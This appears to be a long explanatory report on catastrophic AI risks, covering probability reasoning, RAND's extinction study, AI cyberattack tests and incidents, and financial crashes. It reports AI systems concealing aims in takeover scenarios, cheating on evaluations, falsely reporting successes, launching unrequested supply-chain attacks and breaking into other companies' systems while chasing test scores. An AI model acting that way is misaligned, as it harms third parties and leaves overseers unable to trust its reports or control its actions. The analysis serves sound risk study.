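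The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the five figures were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the answer would be 8.8%, about seven times higher. For most AI scenarios, nobody has good enough evidence to choose between the two sets. Splitting the scenario into more steps can also change the answer. Ten steps at 70% each give less than 3%, so a sceptic can make almost any scenario look negligible by adding steps and forgetting that some become nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. The calculation is most useful for finding which steps matter most and which ones people disagree about. The Delphi study's estimates covered only the final outcome, so they don't show which steps the experts found likely.

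An outcome can also be much more likely than any one chain leading to it if there are many such chains. Suppose ten groups each attack a different bank, each attack has the same 1.2% chance of success, and any one success would stop payments nationwide. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.988 to the tenth power, or about 89%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%.

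Proving that one of these banks is perfectly safe rules out one scenario but lowers the overall chance only from 11.4% to 10.3%. Many arguments about AI overlook this, as when a critic shows that a particular film plot couldn't happen and concludes that the outcome couldn't happen either. The opposite mistake is to treat a long list of scenarios as proof of danger when every one of them contains an impossible step, which makes their combined probability zero.

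### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though the detail cannot make it more likely. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and YouGov blamed it for some of the answers to its poll questions about extinction. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that both students and professionals commit it.

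In April 1982, researchers asked 245 students to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, even though their version excluded floods elsewhere in North America and floods in California with other causes.

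Professionals made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman put a similar question to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the event was more specific.

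Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the option said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police.

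The invasion and the motive were persuasive because they supplied a cause, and AI can do the same for an existing fear. The prediction "A nuclear war will start by 2040" becomes easier to picture when we add "after an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and a nervous president believes it", but the longer version covers far fewer of the ways a war could start. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they thought that using them as the main tool for estimating probability could be highly misleading.

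Scenarios can also make people underestimate a danger. A careful plan in which each step is likely makes a good story, but it can still fail in many ways that are individually improbable and unmemorable. People therefore tend to underestimate the chance of outcomes that have many unlikely causes. A system that is well protected against every failure its designers could describe may still have a considerable chance of failing in some other way.

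People are less likely to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though every man in it also belongs to the first. The error rate fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. Some psychologists think this works because "probable" has several everyday meanings and a count is clearer. Someone judging an AI scenario could imagine 1,000 possible futures, estimate how many include the outcome, and then estimate how many of those also include the particular story. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce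 the error, so the percentages don't show how often people make it in ordinary life.

### Shared causes and probabilistic risk assessment

The 11% figure for the ten banks assumes that success against one bank doesn't change the odds at another. Real banks may buy the same software, rent space in the same data centres and rely on the same AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models and infrastructure can cause systems to fail together instead of one at a time.

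Suppose all ten banks keep their copies with the same firm, and there is a 20% chance that the firm's software has a flaw that lets an intruder erase them. Each bank's own risk is still 1.2%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds falls slightly, from 11% to about 9%, because all ten attacks now depend on the same flaw. But the chance that two or more succeed roughly quadruples, from 0.6% to 2.4%, and the banks would find it hardest to help each other when several fail at once.

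Defences are also weaker when they can fail for the same reason. If two alarm systems each miss one attack in ten, and do so independently, both will miss about one attack in a hundred. If they run the same detection software and therefore miss the same attacks, both will miss one in ten.

Engineers have a formal version of these calculations called probabilistic risk assessment. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The study broke down a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events that engineers could examine, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the aim as finding as many credible accident scenarios as possible and producing a figure,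 such as the probability of a given failure in a year, instead of a yes or no.

An event tree starts with a single event, such as a reactor losing its cooling water, and works forward. At each safety system the tree divides into a success branch and a failure branch, so every path ends in either a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. The bank table is one path through an event tree. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. Its branches meet at logical gates. An AND gate requires every cause to be present, and if the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply. An OR gate requires only one cause, and the probabilities of independent causes combine as they did for the ten banks. Engineers then look for the smallest sets of failures that would cause the disaster, since a set with only one member means that a single fault could defeat the whole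 system.

If two pumps in a fault tree depend on the same power supply, a power cut appears beneath both, so engineers know not to multiply the pumps' failure probabilities as if they were independent. For more complicated connections, they can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues see two advantages in using these networks for AI risks: the networks can represent a cyberattack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and analysts can revise them as tests and incidents provide new evidence. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

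The traditional method suits AI poorly. Reactor engineers can name most of the ways a valve can fail, and they have records of valves failing. General-purpose AI models work in settings their developers can't list in advance, reach their outputs in ways that are hard to inspect, and can make errors that look like correct answers. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that would be, even after a workshop with 22 specialists.

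*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors trace risks both forwards from an AI system's characteristics and backwards from the harm. Under this method, assessors write down their assumptions and report risk in broad bands, because there is too little history to support exact figures. Jackson and colleagues, who include the method's lead developer, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, call it robust and defensible.

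### RAND's study of human extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the most extreme AI scenario, human extinction, in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and described their method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

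Researchers examined three threats: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

For nuclear war, they assumed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and they set aside the safeguards that would make this so hard. They concluded that even then, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

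Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. Vermeer called this a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes a more guarded passage from the report itself, in which the team could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out. The two statements are compatible because a threat can be plausible without being likely.

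The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat, though its authors found AI's part in it unclear.

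The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction in these ways. It would need extinction as its objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. These requirements correspond to several of the six questions. The objective would make the AI act, and control of physical systems would let it reach its target. Persuasion and concealment would keep people from interrupting it, and surviving without maintainers would let it carry out the final steps. An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, according to Scientific American, but Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

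Only a scenario that was "conclusively" an extinction threat could refute the hypothesis, so failing to find one wouldn't show that the risk is small. RAND also analysed the three threats mainly one at a time. It acknowledged that a combination could be worse, because a disease would not have to be as deadly to cause extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

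The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that RAND had tested the wrong event. It argued that an AI trying to get rid of people would not have to kill them all at once, because it could take control first and then choose when and how to kill them. As an example, it cited the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

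This reply weakens two of the barriers in RAND's analysis. An AI in lasting control would have unlimited time to find isolated communities, and could keep its human maintainers until it had machines to replace them. But the argument also needs a causal path by which the AI takes control of the whole world and keeps it, and RAND's study did not examine one. The Rotterdam example doesn't provide one either, because Germany already had an army in the country, the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive a surrender, and the occupation ended after five years. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human control as a separate outcome from extinction, and argue that anyone who predicts it must explain why people could not realistically regain control. The Observatory acknowledged that its scenario was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

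RAND's finding about warheads also leaves open whether AI could start a nuclear war, because the team assumed the launch had already happened and asked who would survive. A war that killed a billion people would fall well short of extinction, and Vermeer himself called an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic". According to The Sociable, the report considered three ways such a war could start: a government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Observatory pointed out that the report treated the last two as serious risks and ruled out extinction only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

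## Cyberattacks on data systems and infrastructure

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission or to stop it working. In a serious attack, the attackers usually find a weakness, get in through it, and spread from the first machine to more important ones. They then steal, lock, erase or alter what they reach, and the victim has to recover. AI speeds up the early stages considerably but has much less effect on recovery, which largely determines how bad the damage is.

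### From the first weakness to recovery

A weakness can be a flaw in a program or just a password that nobody changed. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* covers the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security. It reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in applications open to the public, phishing (messages that trick people into giving access away), misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. Attackers used all four long before AI could help, but AI can search for such openings day and night at little cost.

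The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, many of them using "agentic offensive frameworks", which turn an AI model into an agent with ordinary hacking tools. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said the weaknesses were old and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 computers running the frameworks. Some presumably still belong to legitimate testers, since the frameworks began as tools for testing a company's own defences.

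Attackers usually need either a technical flaw or a person's mistake to get into a system. AI can write convincing phishing messages in any number and do some of the technical work for people who lack the skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that an agent will now write and run attack programs on demand, although some beginners may still find installing the agent daunting. A computer with no outside connection is as hard to reach as before.

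The first machine attackers break into is rarely the one they want, so they look for passwords and permissions that give them access to others. This used to take skilled people days or weeks, and it is the stage where tests have shown AI improving fastest. RAND also saw one model continue from the point a different model had reached in a system, which saved time and money. A victim that cleans up only part of an intrusion may therefore give the next agent a head start.

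What the attackers can do next depends on what the system controls. If they reach important records, recovery depends on offline backups and on staff who have practised restoring from them. Rebuilding can also mean sending people to thousands of machines, which takes time even if AI helps plan the work.

### What the tests have measured

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

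Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published after the model's announcement in April 2026, it completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish. It did so in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures.

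AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The model also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls that no earlier model had managed. But with only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the apparent improvement from three to six may be luck.

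The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The model starts with access to the network and faces no security staff or defensive software. Setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder tests. For the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", it spent five months simulating the network of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with many of the protections a careful firm would install, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the target. AISI gave the models the goal of controlling the research department's computers and let them work out how to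 reach it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The results came out in December 2026.

| Test | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
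| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Two newer models solved it every time, except for a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra that an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours. AISI also saw new behaviour in both newer models, which formed hypotheses about unfamiliar defences and designed experiments to test them.

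Zero Energy still had nobody watching its network. It ran automatic protection on each machine, but one important Windows security feature was off. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details. A watchful security team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours.

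However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

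It is harder to say how fast these abilities are growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the latest models well. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill being tested.

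### OpenAI's Critical classification

OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, above "High". A model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

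On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had, making it the first OpenAI model placed at this level. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

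A company's judgement of its own product needs outside support, especially since calling a model "too dangerous to release in full" can also be good advertising. Zero Energy provides some of that support, because in its tests Astra had only a general goal and faced a hardened network. But neither set of tests included a capable security team. "Critical" describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, and is a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it that way.

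Outside evidence gave less support to another of OpenAI's claims, that Astra was its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within its instructions. In tests that offered models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

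### What real incidents have done

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. It said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them and stole information. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also falsely reported successes, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to confirm the account. Anthropic reported theft but no erased records or failed services.

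In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without permission and with no human attacker involved. They were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed to be trying to understand how the test scored them. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* relays a claim by Erik Vaughan, a security entrepreneur, that the agents took over Hugging Face servers in four regions and gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. That is a second-hand account from a conference speech. OpenAI says that the agents "compromised" another company's systems, a word that covers unauthorised access whether or not anything was destroyed. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen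 its controls. It believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* describes the incident only as a hack of a government site, so it is unclear whether the agent read or changed anyone's data. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents. In one of AISI's evaluations, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

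In these incidents, AI agents several times crossed from a test into somebody else's working systems without being told to. But an agent trying to improve its test score had no reason to destroy the systems it entered, and the spies were after information. A destructive attack would need a different motive or a serious accident.

The closest recent case to a disabled public service is the November 2026 attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has named neither the tools nor the attackers. People lost access to online pension and benefit services, which the department had shut down itself "as a precaution", according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. Pension and benefit payments continued as normal, and the department said it had no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost.

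### Could an attack erase data everywhere?

The popular fear is that an AI could wipe data across the world at once or cut off power to whole countries. Two past disasters, neither caused by AI, show how far a single piece of bad software can spread.

In June 2017, hackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. It spread by itself between computers, partly through a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a fix, and reached the rest of the world through companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman said in 2018 that this took ten days, during which staff worked largely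 by hand. Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

Maersk was also lucky. It kept its directory of users and computers on dozens of connected servers that backed up one another, so NotPetya wiped the backups along with the originals. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that only one copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network.

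The second disaster was an accident that began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million devices by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Technicians had to repair many machines one by one, yet CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the affected Windows systems were running again within a week. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, so the worldwide total must have been higher.

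The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Apple and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows machines protected by other firms' software. Such variety limits any attack that depends on one shared flaw. The data also survived, which is largely why most companies recovered within days.

The Delphi study set its threshold for financial catastrophe at $100 billion. NotPetya did about a tenth of that damage, and the known American losses from CrowdStrike's update were about a twentieth. To reach the threshold, an attack would have to hit far more companies than NotPetya did or keep them shut down for much longer. A program that spread as far as CrowdStrike's update and erased data as NotPetya did might cause that much damage. This scenario is plausible because spread on that scale and data erasure of that kind have already happened separately.

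AI could weaken the protection that comes from variety among networks. NotPetya followed the same instructions everywhere, but an AI agent can adapt to each network it enters. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, attempts on 10,000 different networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a government could easily afford. The attackers would have more difficulty finding a way into each network, obtaining a model without safeguards, and keeping thousands of intrusions hidden until the chosen moment. One early discovery could alert everyone else. Even if the attack succeeded, disconnected copies of the data would survive. Erasing data at many companies at once is therefore plausible, but there is no complete causal path to erasing it everywhere.

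In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, the first blackout that investigators publicly confirmed as a cyberattack. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power nationwide when a voltage problem spread through the grid. Investigators found no cyberattack, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. An attacker who could set off a similar chain of failures might cut a country's power for a day. Keeping it off for weeks would probably require wrecking large equipment that is slow to replace. Cooling Tower, the AISI test closest to such an attack, is only a simulation without defenders.

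Some attacks on physical equipment need very little skill. On 2 November 2026, somebody took over supermarket refrigerators in at least eight European countries, and food spoiled. The attack affected only a few shops in most chains. Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026) reports that it hit six of about 800 Coop stores in Sweden and about 15 of Carrefour's 700 in Belgium. French investigators blamed a similar attack in October on outdated control units from two manufacturers, according to Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*. Neither report connects the attacks with AI. The attacks show that one old product can leave businesses across a continent vulnerable, but the damage may be limited to those that use it.

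### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders have to watch every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Once inside, though, the attacker has to get through several stages unnoticed, and defenders can stop the attack at any of them. AI can help both sides, so its effect depends on which side can use it faster.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have an advantage in using AI agents. A criminal doesn't mind if an agent breaks something, but a hospital can't let one close connections or change settings on live systems until it is sure this won't interrupt care. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" and warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up. The NCSC suggests that organisations automate the lowest-risk tasks first, which often means letting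 AI advise a person.

Safeguards can also slow down defenders, a problem that criminals using downloaded models don't have. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

There is also good evidence that AI speeds up defence. Two British pilot programmes have helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. AISI's engineers had several AI models search their research platform for configuration mistakes. In a search that cost less than £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data. AISI thought routine checks would probably have missed the flaw. Once the owner fixes such a flaw, neither human attackers nor AI models can use it.

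Defenders can also get the strongest models first. AI companies restrict their most capable systems, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with the safeguards removed. AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Companies and agencies with access now therefore have perhaps half a year to find their worst flaws before many more attackers can look for them.

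That head start is most useful to organisations that can repair their systems quickly. Haigh recommends fixing serious flaws within hours, which a large software company may manage but many other organisations can't. After the October attack on French shops, the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel began securing the equipment it looks after. Three weeks later, about 10% of it was still unprotected, including some in the shops that the November attack hit. Most of the affected units from one manufacturer, Danfoss, were older products that no longer received security updates. For equipment like this, better ways of finding flaws help attackers more than owners, whose best defence is to disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

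## Market crashes and attacks on the financial system

An "AI crash" can mean two things. When central banks warn of one, they usually mean that investors may have paid too much for AI companies and lent them too much money to build data centres. The popular fear is that criminals, a hostile state or an AI agent could crash a market or disable the banks. An investment bust can happen without an attack or faulty software, because share prices can collapse when customers spend less on AI than investors had hoped.

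### The risk of an investment bust

The Bank of England warned of an AI bubble in December 2025 (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then spends the money on its chips.

The biggest builders of data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The builders' commitments exceed $4 trillion when leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt in their accounts are included, according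 to the Chinese-language World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

If AI earned less than investors expected, share prices would fall. Funds that had bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell some to repay their lenders, which would push prices down further. Data centre owners could then struggle to renew their loans. Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, points out in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that data centres' chips may be obsolete before the loans that paid for them fall due. Investors also expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts, so governments could suffer too.

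Milder versions of this happened twice in 2026. AI and semiconductor shares fell sharply in July, and investors who had borrowed to buy them made the fall worse by selling, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, though they later regained some of it. The Bank of England found little spillover into other markets.

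Experts disagree about how closely the boom resembles past bubbles. The Reuters journalists Koranyi and Canepa reported from a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, saw a resemblance to booms like the British railway mania of the 1840s. At the same conference, Adrian said that AI did not look like a classic bubble so far, because profits had been strong and investors were still choosing between companies, selling software firms while they bought chipmakers. He spoke on 30 June, before the falls in July and November.

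Requiring banks to hold more capital would help them survive a bust but would not keep out intruders, and better computer security would not stop shares from being overpriced. But the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that a cyberattack could hit during some other financial stress and amplify it. Banks that had just lost money on AI loans would be less able to help a bank that had lost the use of its computers.

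### False news and bank runs

The simplest way to attack a market is to publish a false report. Traders or their programs sell before anyone has checked it, and the falling price prompts others to sell until a trusted source denies the story.

On 23 April 2013, hackers who supported the Syrian government took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and falsely announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. They did not need AI to do this. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within a couple of minutes, and the companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

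On 22 May 2023, an image that was probably made with AI appeared to show smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Several Twitter accounts with verification badges, which anyone could buy at the time, shared it, including one posing as the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, then recovered within minutes as the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that a trusted source matters more than a convincing picture. AI makes convincing pictures almost free, but an attacker would still have to take over a news agency's account to post from it. An AI agent that can break into company networks might also help with that.

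Neither case triggered the usual safeguards. American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but only when the price is far from recent prices, and a sale normally stands even if the seller believed a lie. An attacker who had bet on a fall could therefore profit from it.

A lie about a bank could do more lasting harm than one that only moves share prices, which can recover once the lie is exposed. A bank has most of its deposits tied up in long-term loans, so it can't repay everyone at once. If customers expect others to withdraw their money, it makes sense for them to withdraw first, even if they doubt the rumour.

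Suppose criminals release a fake video of a bank's chief executive admitting huge losses. Customers see it on their phones and move their money within minutes. To pay them, the bank sells long-term bonds for less than it paid, so it now has real losses. Customers with larger deposits notice and leave, and so do customers of similar banks.

Something similar happened in Bulgaria on 27 June 2014, when customers of First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly $550 million) within hours, after anonymous emails and text messages claimed the bank was in trouble. Another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed the week before, which made the messages easier to believe. The government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the country's banks, police arrested several suspects, and First Investment Bank survived.

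Depositors can now withdraw money much faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. They were reacting to a real loss that the bank had announced on its bonds, not to invented news.

Deposit insurance is the main defence against a run, since fully insured customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. American insurance covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. Central banks can also lend to a sound bank that offers good assets as security, but Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared enough of its assets for such a loan and could not move them in time. A bank's denial may not stop a run either, because people expect a failing bank to deny it.

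Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, mention in a footnote that a viral deepfake could cause a bank run with systemic consequences, but give no example or probability. They wrote the paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the European Union's financial system. The scenario is plausible because false messages have started a run before and phones have made runs faster, and it is most dangerous for a bank that already has problems to hide.

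### Trading programs that react alike

Trading programs can crash a market even without false news. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which American regulators reconstructed almost second by second.

At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell later at a price fixed today. The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of trading in the contract, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, mostly to one another. This raised trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

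In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Other buyers had largely disappeared. The Dow fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, mostly within a few minutes, and a few shares traded for a cent.

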